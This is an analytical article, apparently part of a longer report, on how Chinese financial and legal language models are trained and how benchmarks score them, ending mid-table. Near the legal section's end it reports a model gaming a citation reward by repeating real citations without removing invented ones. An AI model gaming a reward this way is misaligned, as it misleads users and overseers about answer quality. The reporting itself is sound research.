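Du Xiaoman, a financial technology company, has used similar methods on a series of base models. It built XuanYuan 2.0 in 2023 on BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, so this version does not have an English base. *XuanYuan 2.0* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2023) describes "hybrid-tuning", a method meant to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills while it learns new ones. The team shuffled together general text, financial text, general instructions and financial instructions, and trained the model on all of it at once rather than in two separate stages.

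The financial text came from sources such as news, market reports, analysts' commentary and social media. The team turned it into instructions using Self-QA, in which a language model reads a document and writes questions and answers about it. This covers many topics with little human work, but if the model misreads a document, its mistake becomes a training answer. The questions can also omit dates that the answers depend on. For example, if a news story from March reports that a bank pays 2% on deposits, the resulting question may ask what the bank pays without mentioning March.

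It is hard to judge how well hybrid-tuning worked, because Zhang and colleagues publish no scores and no comparison with ordinary two-stage training. They report that human evaluators found the model knowledgeable about finance. They also don't say how much financial text they used. Their table of settings lists 366 billion training tokens, but that is the figure BLOOM's developers reported for the original model.

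In September 2023 the company switched to Meta's Llama 2 as the base for XuanYuan-70B. According to *Duxiaoman-DI/XuanYuan-70B*, the continued pretraining data was three parts Chinese to one part English and included financial news, company announcements and financial encyclopaedias. The team also extended the context length to 8,192 tokens at this stage, because financial documents are long. It next tuned the chat version on 10 million open-source instructions in several languages, then on 200,000 of its own, covering general and financial subjects. Presumably the larger set taught the model to follow instructions in general, and the smaller set taught it the kind of answer the company wanted.

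News and announcements show a model how people write about markets, but unlike encyclopaedias they are full of figures that soon go out of date. Next-token training doesn't mark these figures as temporary unless the text includes the date and the model learns to connect it with them.

Duxiaoman-DI trained a smaller version, built on the English base model Llama 2 13B, with a more flexible data mix. On its page *XuanYuan 13B Chat*, the company says that it adjusted the proportions of languages and subjects during pretraining, and that it used Self-QA and hybrid training for the instructions, as it had with the BLOOM model.

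The next versions added training on preferences. Featherless' *XuanYuan2 70B Chat* (2024) lists more pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Featherless' *Duxiaoman-DI/Llama3-XuanYuan3-70B-Chat* (2024) describes a reward model specifically for finance in XuanYuan3, which is built on Llama 3 70B. This kind of training can teach a model which of two answers an expert would prefer, but it cannot correct a mistake that the people or the reward model fail to detect.

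### Cornucopia and DISC-FinLLM

Cornucopia is among the cheaper models in the field to train. Its developers skipped continued pretraining and tuned two existing models, Meta's LLaMA-7B and a Chinese-LLaMA-7B from the Linly project, directly on financial questions and answers to make separate versions. SourcePulse's *Cornucopia-LLaMA-Fin-Chinese* names two developers, Yangmu Yu and Wenhuan Hong, although a single account made all the changes to the code. It lists a ban on commercial use of the weights, despite the project's advertising.

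*聚宝盆* gives the size of the first version's training data as "12M" without a unit. This more likely means megabytes than millions of pairs, because the developers went through the data ten times on a single A100 processor, which would have taken months with 12 million pairs. Twelve megabytes of Chinese text would be about four million characters, or roughly 16,000 pairs as long as the project's printed example.

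The questions cover insurance, investment products, shares, funds, loans, credit cards and social security, according to InfoQ's *基于中文金融知识的 LLaMA 系微调模型的智能问答系统* (2023), a blog post that appears to reproduce the project's documentation. The developers took some questions from public datasets and scraped others from websites. According to the post, the data was partly inaccurate and lacked variety, and the developers planned to improve it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

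One example of training data concerns commercial bills, which companies use to promise payment at a later date. The answer gives the longest permitted term as six months, which is correct today. But electronic bills could run for a year from 2009 until the end of 2022, and a new regulation cut the limit to six months in January 2023. The item is undated, so nobody can tell whether the writer knew the new rule or copied an old text about paper bills. A model trained on it would have given an incomplete answer before the change and a correct one afterwards, with no change in its weights.

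DISC-FinLLM, from Fudan University, uses a Chinese base model, Baichuan-13B. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DISC-FinLLM*, split their roughly 250,000 training examples into four groups and trained a separate LoRA module on each:

| Module | Examples | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 63,000 | Conversation about financial questions |
| Tasks | 110,000 | Extracting and classifying information in financial texts |
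| Computing | 57,000 | When and how to use a calculator or another tool |
| Retrieval | 20,000 | Analysis based on supplied documents |

Separate modules prevent one kind of training from interfering with another. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), who built *SilverSight*, a later financial model with several experts, also warn that mixed financial data can cause conflicts between tasks. They found that a well-chosen 10% of their data worked almost as well as all of it. Chen and colleagues report that their four modules did better on exam questions than one model trained on everything. But they changed all the weights of the single model and used LoRA for the modules, so the difference may be due to the training method rather than the separation.

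Another practical drawback is that the system loads only one module at a time, but some questions need two. For example, a user who asks how much a bank's profit grew last quarter needs both current figures and a calculation.

The consulting examples in DISC-FinLLM's training data carry the greatest risk of introducing foreign assumptions. Its developers translated questions from FiQA, an English dataset, and had ChatGPT write new answers. They also had ChatGPT write whole conversations on topics from a Chinese economics forum. They prompted ChatGPT for answers that fit "China's national conditions", but many FiQA questions come from English-language investment forums and are based on foreign accounts and taxes. DISC-FinLLM could therefore pick up American assumptions even though its base model is Chinese, so errors of this kind do not prove that an English base model is to blame.

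Consulting questions come without a source, so the model has to learn to answer them from memory. The other groups of training data are safer because they rely less on memory. For part of the task data, ChatGPT wrote questions about paragraphs from financial news and research summaries published between January and August 2023. The model receives each paragraph with its question, so it mainly learns to find answers in a text. The computing module also avoids relying on memory. The model writes a command for the calculator, and the program pauses and inserts the calculator's result into the text. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but not a wrong formula or an outdated interest rate.

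### Rewarding the right answer

Newer financial models add reinforcement learning and mostly start from Chinese base models. *RealFin* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the base of Fin-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B as the base of DianJin-R1-32B. Both projects use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

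advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Unlike instruction tuning, this method does not require the model to copy anyone's wording. The model can reach the answer through its own reasoning, including faulty reasoning that happens to produce the right answer.

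*Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) began with instruction tuning on 60,091 examples in Chinese and English. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote out the reasoning for each example, and Qwen2.5-72B removed those it rated as inconsistent or poorly suited to finance. More than half the examples cover basic business knowledge such as compliance and financial terms. Others involve calculations, program code and postgraduate entrance exams from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, which financial experts checked. GRPO then rewarded correct answers in the required format. The training data can still contain errors if DeepSeek makes a mistake that Qwen doesn't filter out, or if the answer key is out of date.

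The training data of *DianJin-R1* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen DianJin team, includes Chinese financial exam questions and the company's own compliance cases. Baidu's *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes continued pretraining followed by training in reasoning and tool use. According to SourcePulse's *XuanYuan*, Du Xiaoman's preview model XuanYuan-FinX1 is built on Llama 3.1, an English base model, and uses one reward model for the result and another for the individual reasoning steps.

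A sample answer from Fin-R1 shows why the steps matter. The model is asked to compare two options for a client with 500,000 yuan, taking tax into account. One is a three-year deposit at 3.5%, compounded annually, and the other is a three-year government bond at 4%. The model correctly calculates that the deposit would grow to 554,358.94 yuan and the bond would return 560,000. It then assumes a 20% tax on the deposit interest, which reduces the deposit to 543,487.15 yuan, and recommends the bond. But China has not taxed individuals' interest on savings deposits since October 2008, so the bond's real advantage is about 5,600 yuan, not 16,500.

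The reference answer consists of one recommendation, to choose the bond. A program that compares only conclusions would therefore give this response full marks.

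## What legal training does to test results

Developers can compare a legal model with its base model or with the best general model available. Comparing it with its base shows what the legal training added. A law firm choosing a system also needs the comparison with the best general model, because a legal model can improve a great deal on a weak base and still be a poor choice. Published results often include only one of these comparisons, and some use the wrong base.

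### How LawBench keeps score

Fei and colleagues tested 51 models in 2023 on LawBench, which has 20 tasks. Two test memory by having the model recite an article of a statute from its number and answer bar exam questions about legal rules. Ten test whether it understands legal text, for instance by having it find the suspects and victims named in a judgment. In the other eight, it applies the law to facts, for instance to predict a charge or a prison term, add up the value of stolen goods or advise a member of the public.

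Each of the 20 tasks has a score out of 100, and the headline figure is their average. The tasks use different measures, so the average is not a percentage of right answers. The score for exam questions is the percentage the model answers correctly, while the score for recited articles, summaries and advice is based on how closely the wording follows a reference text. An answer that differs from the reference only in calling a contract 有效 (valid) instead of 无效 (void) has one wrong character and loses almost no marks.

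The marking of prison terms is generous too. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, give the formula, which for a single case is

score = 1 − |log(*p* + 1) − log(*t* + 1)| / log 216

Here *p* is the predicted term in months and *t* is the term the court imposed. If the court imposed 10 months and the model predicts 20, the prediction still scores 0.88, or 88 out of 100.

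On most tasks, a program searches the model's text for the answer and gives zero if it cannot find one. A model can therefore gain many points by learning to state its answers in the expected form, even if it learns no law.

### Gains over the base model

Fei and colleagues compare three legal models with their base models, and all three legal models score far higher.

| Legal model | Base model in the comparison | Base model's average | Legal model's average |
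|---|---|---|---|
| ChatLaw-13B | Ziya-LLaMA-13B | 17.99 | 32.76 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory (LuWen) | Baichuan-7B | 15.09 | 31.41 |
| Lawyer LLaMA | LLaMA-13B | 8.74 | 25.32 |

The gain in the Lawyer LLaMA row includes the benefit of learning Chinese, so the comparison is not matched. The model's developers started from Chinese-LLaMA, as Fei and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper.

Baichuan-7B had no instruction tuning, so part of Wisdom-Interrogatory's gain comes from learning to respond to requests at all. General instruction tuning, with no special legal training, raised the score of another Chinese base model, InternLM-7B, from 16.27 to 34.62, a larger gain than any in the table.

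ChatLaw-13B provides the cleanest evidence, because Ziya-LLaMA-13B could already follow instructions. Its scores on individual tasks show where the improvement came from.

| Task | Ziya-LLaMA-13B | ChatLaw-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting an article | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Bar exam questions on legal rules | 30.0 | 28.4 |
| Bar exam questions on cases | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| Naming the article that applies to a crime | 10.2 | 33.3 |
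| Naming the charge | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| Summarising a news report | 2.0 | 38.5 |
| Predicting prison terms (average of two tasks) | 0.8 | 74.9 |
| All 20 tasks | 18.0 | 32.8 |

ChatLaw-13B did slightly worse than its base model, Ziya, at reciting articles of law and on both sets of exam questions. Half of its overall gain over Ziya came from the two prison-term tasks, where Ziya scored below 1. The original LLaMA-7B, which could barely write Chinese, scored above 40 on both tasks, so Ziya was almost certainly failing to state a term that the grading program could read. Legal training made ChatLaw much better at naming the article that applies to a crime, although part of that gain may come from the form of its answers.

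The larger ChatLaw-33B averaged only 26.14. It scored 34.2 on exam questions about cases, the highest of the legal models, but just 5.35 at naming articles of criminal law. This fits TechNode's report that the model reasoned well but struggled to answer in Chinese.

Legal training can make a model memorise statutes. Wisdom-Interrogatory scored 43.05 for reciting articles, the highest of all 51 models, compared with 0.03 for Baichuan-7B and 15.38 for GPT-4. But it got only 15.4% of the bar exam questions on legal rules right, less than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The grading program marks a reply as wrong if it names no option or more than one, so the format of the model's replies may explain part of the shortfall. Either way, a user could not assume that the model would apply a rule correctly just because it recited the rule accurately.

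### The gap to GPT-4 in 2023

Fuzi.mingcha had the highest average of the legal models, at 33.05, but GPT-4 averaged 52.35. Fuzi's lead over the other legal models is doubtful because it depends on a score of 97.59 for answering questions about a judgment, a task on which GPT-4 came next with 56.50. The questions came from a public 2019 competition, and Fei and colleagues suspect that Fuzi's training data was contaminated with test questions or their answers. If Fuzi had only matched GPT-4 on this task, its average would have been 31.0, behind both ChatLaw-13B and Wisdom-Interrogatory.

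Seven of the nine legal models also scored lower when the prompt included a worked example. The other two were versions of LaWGPT, which had scored below 10 without the example. Fuzi fell to 28.78 and Wisdom-Interrogatory to 27.74, while GPT-4 rose to 53.85 and the general model Qwen-7B-Chat rose from 37.00 to 38.99. Fei and colleagues think that training mostly on legal instructions weakened the models' general ability to follow instructions. A lawyer who gave one of these models a sample memo and asked for another like it might therefore have got a worse answer than without the sample.

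These results are out of date, as general models have since improved greatly on the same tasks. GPT-4 scored 52.5 at naming the article of criminal law that applies to a set of facts. In tests that Hu, Xiao and colleagues published in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 86.5. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored only 30.6, slightly below Wisdom-Interrogatory's 32.8, despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. Even a very large model can evidently do badly on Chinese statutes if its training text included few of them.

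One legal model, InternLM-Law, did overtake the 2023 version of GPT-4 on LawBench. Its developers report that it had the highest average of the models they tested and beat GPT-4 on 13 of the 20 tasks. But six of the seven people who wrote the InternLM-Law paper also worked on LawBench, so they knew its task formats well. Several tasks come from public competitions that release training questions in the same format as the test questions. A developer can train a model on these without using the test questions, and the model will then do better on LawBench than on similar questions that a client phrases differently.

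### LaWGPT's gain of 0.7 points

*LaWGPT* reports results for only the eight LawBench tasks that involve applying the law. On these, the LaWGPT model averaged 17.4, compared with 16.7 for LLaMA-7B, 44.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 54.0 for GPT-4. LaWGPT beat LLaMA on five tasks and lost on three. Its score rose most for naming the charge, from 7.0 to 15.7, and fell most for predicting a prison term when the prompt included the text of the relevant article, from 54.2 to 40.8.

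The comparison uses the wrong base model. The LaWGPT team started from Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B, which had already been trained on Chinese text, so the 0.7 points are the combined effect of Chinese training and legal training. If the Chinese training alone added more than 0.7 points, the legal training made the model worse. Testing Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B on the same eight tasks would separate the two effects, but neither the LaWGPT team nor Fei and colleagues report such a test.

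It is also unclear which version of LaWGPT the figures describe. After rounding, they match those Fei and colleagues published for a version called beta 1.1, so they probably come from the same test. Fei and colleagues say that beta 1.1 had instruction tuning on 350,000 questions and answers but no continued pretraining on judgments. The LaWGPT paper describes a model that had both.

The earlier beta 1.0 did have both, according to Fei and colleagues, and it averaged 1.51 across all 20 tasks, compared with 9.72 for LLaMA-7B and 9.91 for beta 1.1. They conclude that a better base model and good instructions help more than pretraining a weak base on judgments. That may be right, but this comparison cannot prove it, because the two beta versions differ in their base models and instructions as well as in pretraining.

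LaWGPT beta 1.1 got only 4.2% of LawBench's exam questions on rules and 6.2% of those on cases right, even though it may well have seen some of them in training. Its training data included about three quarters of JEC-QA, from which LawBench takes its exam questions. One possible reason for the low scores is that some JEC-QA questions have several correct options, like the maritime question that the LaWGPT team prints. A model trained on these may name two options, which LawBench marks as wrong because it uses only questions with one correct option.

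### Writing a court's reasoning and ruling

By 2026, researchers were testing models on tasks closer to a judge's work. In *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), models receive the facts that a court found and must write the court's reasoning and ruling. The test uses 3,462 real judgments from 2019 to 2024: 1,650 civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative (cases against government bodies). An earlier test, JuDGE, uses 501 judgments and covers only criminal cases.

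ChJGBench does not reward similar wording. A second model, Qwen3-Plus, extracts the charges, cited articles, amounts and other elements from each text, and fixed formulas then compare them with the real judgment. In a check by the team, 99.4% of the extractions were accurate. The score for cited articles is

2 × articles cited by both / (articles the model cites + articles the court cites)

and the score for a fine, a payment or a prison term is

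1 − |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the model's figure and *b* is the court's.

In a case that Hu, Xiao and colleagues print, a man sold petrol without a licence and later turned himself in. The court cited five articles of the Criminal Law, fined him 20,000 yuan and gave him a suspended sentence of eight months. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, cited three articles, two of which the court had also cited, and proposed a fine of 50,000 yuan and a year in prison. ChJGBench's formulas would give it 0.5 for the articles, 0.4 for the fine and 0.67 for the prison term. None of the formulas for criminal outcomes covers suspension, even though it determines whether the defendant goes to prison.

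The formula for articles can also penalise a good answer. Another model in the same example cited Article 52, on how courts set fines. Hu, Xiao and colleagues call this a correct addition, but it was not on the court's list, so the formula would count it as a mistake.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for each type of case, followed by the scores for cited articles alone.

| Model | Criminal | Civil | Administrative | Articles, criminal | Articles, civil | Articles, administrative |
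|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.701 | 0.676 | 0.677 | 0.442 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.763 | 0.682 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.465 | 0.516 |
| Grok-4 | 0.752 | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.610 | 0.397 | 0.544 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.776 | 0.658 | 0.653 | 0.687 | 0.232 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.772 | 0.634 | 0.624 | 0.643 | 0.216 | 0.429 |
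| LegalOne-8B (legal) | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.572 | 0.718 | 0.424 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.525 | 0.504 | 0.173 | 0.257 |
| WisdomInterrogatory (legal) | 0.367 | 0.395 | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.079 | 0.115 |

LegalOne-8B did well for its size. *LegalOne* (2026) describes three training phases, which add legal knowledge, teach the model to write out its reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning. Its developers say that it outperforms earlier Chinese legal models. ChJGBench is good evidence for this because none of LegalOne's developers worked on it. The model tied for second on criminal cases, and on civil cases it cited the right articles about twice as often as Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-R1, two much larger Chinese models.

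It fell behind on the other tasks in civil and administrative cases. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which got fewer of the articles right, was better at predicting what an administrative court would order (0.713 against 0.574). Hu, Kong and colleagues suggest that criminal judgments follow more uniform patterns, while civil and administrative ones involve a wider range of claims and remedies. If so, training on court documents would help most where cases are very similar.

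Changes in the law may also help explain the low scores for civil articles. A court that ordered a borrower to repay a loan in 2020 would have cited Article 206 of the Contract Law. The same rule is now Article 675 of the Civil Code. ChJGBench requires the statute's name and article number to match, so a model that cites the current rule for a 2020 judgment scores zero for that citation. By contrast, the Criminal Law kept its name and most of its numbering throughout the period.

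Contamination is possible here as well. The judgments come from China Judgments Online, the official public database, and Hu, Kong and colleagues say they cannot tell whether any of the models were trained on these judgments. There is less reason to suspect favouritism, because some members of the team also developed WisdomInterrogatory, which came last on all three types of case.

ChJGBench does not compare LegalOne with its own base model or with any general model known to be as small, so the results cannot show how much of its performance comes from legal training. The developers of the leading general models it did test, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, have since released successors, which a firm choosing a system now would need to test.

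### Answering open questions

Clients seldom supply a list of established facts. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law. Of these, 473 are requests for practical legal advice, mostly from real users, and 176 are exam-style problems. Legal experts wrote 12,337 marking criteria, an average of 19 per question, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The model Qwen3.6-27B checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum possible.

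In one example, an owner has mortgaged a car to one creditor and pledged it to another, and a garage is holding it over an unpaid repair bill. An answer earns 10 points for the correct order of payment (garage, mortgage, pledge), 8 for explaining why the garage comes first, and 8 for explaining why the registered mortgage comes before the later pledge. It can also earn points for citing the right articles of the Civil Code, and it loses points for reversing the order. The answer that Chen and colleagues print earns 26 points but cites no articles.

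The table shows some of the results as percentages. The hard questions are the 117 on which every model scored below 75%.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions | Legal accuracy | Clarity and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2 | 48.9 | 68.5 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 75.1 | 51.3 | 69.5 | 94.6 |
| LegalOne-8B (legal) | 65.1 | 36.7 | 61.7 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 87.5 |
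| GPT-5.2 | 56.4 | 40.1 | 37.8 | 86.0 |
| Farui-Plus (legal) | 17.9 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 50.8 |
| LawLLM-7B (legal) | 10.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 33.7 |
| SaulLM-54B (legal, not for Chinese law) | 9.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 28.3 |

LegalOne-8B came eighth overall and twelfth on the hard questions. It did better on legal accuracy than on other skills, ranking sixth, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other legal models did very badly. Chen and colleagues point out that most of them are older, so their low scores do not prove that legal training is harmful. SaulLM-54B's developers trained it mainly for legal work outside China, and its score suggests that such training helps little with questions about Chinese law.

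Every model, including the general ones, scored higher for clarity than for legal accuracy. GPT-5.2 had one of the widest gaps, with 86.0 for clarity and 37.8 for accuracy. In 2023, a reader might have recognised a general model's weak legal answer by its clumsy Chinese. By 2026, the leading general models wrote too well for that, even without legal training. LexRubric penalises overconfident advice but does not measure calibration.

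LegalOne may have had an advantage, because LexRubric's two lead authors also led the LegalOne project. But the choice of questions may have favoured large models. Chen and colleagues tried each question on three Qwen3 models of different sizes and flagged it if the scores clearly contradicted the expected order. They then revised the marking criteria and dropped questions that still failed to separate strong answers from weak ones. Some of the dropped questions could have been ones where a small model with the right specialist knowledge does better than a large one without it.

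The marking seems sound enough for ranking models. On a sample of 50 questions, Qwen3.6-27B agreed with human experts on 79% of criteria and put 90% of pairs of models in the same order as the experts did. Three other models used as markers gave almost identical rankings. But Qwen3.6-27B disagreed with the experts on about a fifth of the criteria, so its score for a single answer could be quite wrong.

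### The same legal training on Llama and Qwen

Hu, Xiao and colleagues provide the matched comparisons that most of this research lacks. In 2026 they reported giving the same legal training to Llama-3.1-8B, an English-centred model, and to Qwen3-8B, a Chinese-developed one. They tested both on most of ChJGBench's measures, with these results:

| Model | Average | Cited articles | Criminal charges |
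|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.337 | 0.099 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with legal training | 0.645 | 0.437 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.641 | 0.315 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3-8B with legal training | 0.779 | 0.689 | 0.974 |

Legal training clearly helped both models, and Llama gained more than twice as much as Qwen. But after training on 2.73 million legal examples, Llama only reached roughly the level where Qwen had started, so a team that chose the English base could have got a similar result by downloading Qwen and using it without legal training. Qwen3-8B is also a newer model, so the gap is not all due to language.

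The trained Qwen model also beat every large general model in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro at 0.747. This is the strongest result in favour of specialisation, but the comparison considerably favoured the trained model. Yinghao Hu is the first author of both ChJGBench and this paper. The team drew the questions and answers for both training and testing from court documents, and its reinforcement learning directly rewarded the measures that the test uses. The team also left out the amounts payable in administrative cases, on which no model had scored above 0.441 in the original ChJGBench results. It says that its training and test sets do not overlap, which would rule out copied answers from this stage of training, but the model still had far more training on this task than Gemini did.

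Results on other tests suggest that some of the improvement carries over. On LawBench, training raised Qwen's score for naming charges from 53.7 to 66.6, the best of any model tested, and for naming articles from 79.2 to 84.8. Llama's score rose from 5.7 to 77.1 on articles but only from 22.3 to 28.8 on charges. These tasks also concern Chinese criminal cases, so they are close to the training material. Nobody has reported how the trained models do on LexRubric's open questions.

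The method itself has two stages. In the first, the models learn from examples that contain a question, several pages of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and the court's answer. The reasoning averages 3,922 tokens and the answer 902, so ordinary instruction tuning would devote about 81% of the loss to the reasoning. The team instead averaged the loss over each part separately and gave the two equal weight:

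*L* = ½ × (average loss per reasoning token) + ½ × (average loss per answer token)

This raised Qwen's score to 0.767, compared with 0.740 for ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. Reinforcement learning then added 0.012. Ordinary tuning on a large set of court cases would therefore have achieved about 70% of the total gain.

In the second stage, the team also tried rewarding the model for the share of its citations that matched real statutes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, that share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for citing the same articles as the court barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat citations, and went from about 3 per answer to more than 12. If an answer cites two real articles and one invented one, 67% of its citations are real. Citing each real article five times raises the share to 91% without removing the invented one.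 The team's own method switches off such a reward once the model stops improving on a separate set of cases. This kept citations to about 4 per answer and raised the score for citing the same articles as the court to 0.681.

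## What financial training does to test results

Hu, Xiao and colleagues could measure the effect of legal training because they trained Llama and Qwen on the same material and tested both models before and after. Evidence on Chinese financial models is weaker. Five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 include such models, but none compares a Chinese financial model built on an English base with that base. One compares two financial models with the Chinese base they share. The other four compare financial models with general ones of different sizes and ages, and the results vary greatly from task to task.

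CNFinBench is the broadest of the five. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues (2026) used it to test 22 models on about 12,000 single questions and 321 longer dialogues. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

| Model | Certification exams | Reading reports | Calculation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.3 | 78.5 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 81.7 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
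| FinGPT-mt (financial) | 1.3 | 58.3 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| TigerBot-70B-base-v2 (listed as financial) | 1.0 | 72.5 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| Fin-R1 (financial) | 31.6 | 75.8 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| TouchstoneGPT-7B (financial) | 57.9 | 70.3 | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6 | 81.6 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 | 84.6 | 81.4 | 59.3 |

FinGPT-mt comes closest to a matched comparison, since its developers adapted Meta's Llama 3 8B with LoRA. It scored far below both general Llama models on all four tasks. But those models have almost nine times as many parameters, and Ding and colleagues did not test Llama 3 8B itself, so size alone could explain the gap. TigerBot is close to the general Llama models in size, and its developers started from Llama 2. But they describe it as a multilingual model for many tasks, and the version tested is a base model without tuning for conversation, so little can be learned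 about financial training from its scores.

The test settings also distort some scores. Ding and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens, so a model that writes out its reasoning can be cut off before it reaches a conclusion. GLM-4.5, a strong general model, scored 1.7 on a yes-or-no fraud task where random guessing would score about 50, so it presumably failed to state an answer. Fin-R1 also writes out its reasoning, and its scores may be too low for the same reason.

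### Exam knowledge

Financial training had its best result in CNFinBench on the certification exams. TouchstoneGPT has only seven billion parameters but scored more than three times as high as either Llama model and came close to Qwen2.5-72B. The marking program shuffles the options and gives credit only if the model picks the right one in every order. TouchstoneGPT is built on Qwen2, a Chinese-developed model that was not in the test, so some of its lead over Llama probably comes from its base model.

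Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, wrote 210 new questions in the style of China's accountancy exam, three for each of 70 concepts such as leases and long-term investment decisions, and tested 30 models on them. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place with 84%. Of the two financial models, CFGPT2-7B, from Tongji University, scored 38%, and FinMA-7B, an adaptation of LLaMA, scored 19%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general model no bigger than the financial ones, scored 62%. The test did not include the base model of either financial model.

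CFGPT2 did better on older questions. When the team used 101 accounting questions from FinEval, a benchmark that has been public since 2023, CFGPT2 scored 48%, level with Llama 3.1 405B. On the new questions it was 19 points behind Llama. CFGPT2's training data may have contained FinEval questions or similar ones. Alternatively, CFGPT2 may be stronger on the concepts that the FinEval questions cover, which are only 38 of the 70.

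The way Kuang and colleagues collected the answers probably affected the scores too. Before the program picks a token at random, a setting called temperature, *T*, changes the model's probabilities:

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At a temperature close to 0, the program always picks the most probable token. The team used 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a model gives the right letter a probability of 70% and each of the other three 10%, it would answer correctly every time near 0 but only 63% of the time at 1.2. Averaging ten answers per question, as the team did, reduces the effect of chance but does not correct this loss. If the most probable letter is wrong, the high temperature raises the score, because the model sometimes picks the right letter by chance. The setting therefore moves scores towards the level of guessing and probably narrows the gap between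 strong and weak models.

The team also limited each answer to 64 tokens. That is enough for the single letter the prompt asks for, but it leaves little room to work out a tax liability. A model that writes an explanation first may run out of tokens before it gives the letter. GPT-4o scored 52%, ten points below Qwen2.5-7B, which is odd if the test measures only accounting knowledge. Kuang and colleagues did not repeat the test with other settings, so nobody knows how much these two settings affected the ranking.

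FinCDM is a method meant to give more detail than a total score. It uses the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers to estimate which concepts the model has mastered. Gemini and Doubao had the same total, but Gemini was stronger on leases and contingencies, and Doubao on investment and financing decisions. A bank choosing a model for lease accounting would want to know this. But the estimates are based on three questions per concept, and some look strange. FinCDM estimates that CFGPT2 has mastered 19 concepts and Llama 3.1 405B only 11, although Llama answered far more questions correctly.

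### Reading reports and calculating

Financial training brought no visible advantage in reading reports. In CNFinBench, the general models scored between 76.7 and 84.6 on this task, and four of the five financial models scored between 58.3 and 75.8. The fifth, ICE-INTERN-full-7B, scored 81.4 but got zero on both the certification exams and the calculations. The task is also easier than reading whole reports. Its questions draw on annual and quarterly reports from listed Chinese companies, but the models had a context length of only 2,048 tokens, so the prompts could have contained only extracts.

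The models' scores differed much more on calculation, which required them to find the figures in a passage and then work through several steps. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, scored 91.4. Fin-R1 scored 19.2, slightly below both Llama models, even though its developers had used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The 512-token limit may have lowered Fin-R1's score, but DeepSeek-R1 also tends to reason at length and still scored highest.

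A score for the final figure does not show where a calculation went wrong. FinChain, a 2025 benchmark, generates questions from templates with code that computes each intermediate result, so a program can check the model's working line by line. Such a check would have caught the mistake in Fin-R1's comparison of a deposit with a government bond, which reached the right recommendation but deducted a tax that no longer applied. However, *RealFin* points out that FinChain and similar tests assume that every question contains all the necessary information, whereas clients' questions often leave some out.

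### Finding errors in documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the only exact comparison. The researchers collected 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, published after February 2025. They used GPT-4o to insert errors, and five financial experts checked the results. Some errors are obvious, such as the date 31 April. Others take knowledge or careful reading to spot, such as a reference to the wrong law or a growth rate that contradicts a table. A model scores only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the type of error.

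Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.37 | 7.49 | 9.85 |
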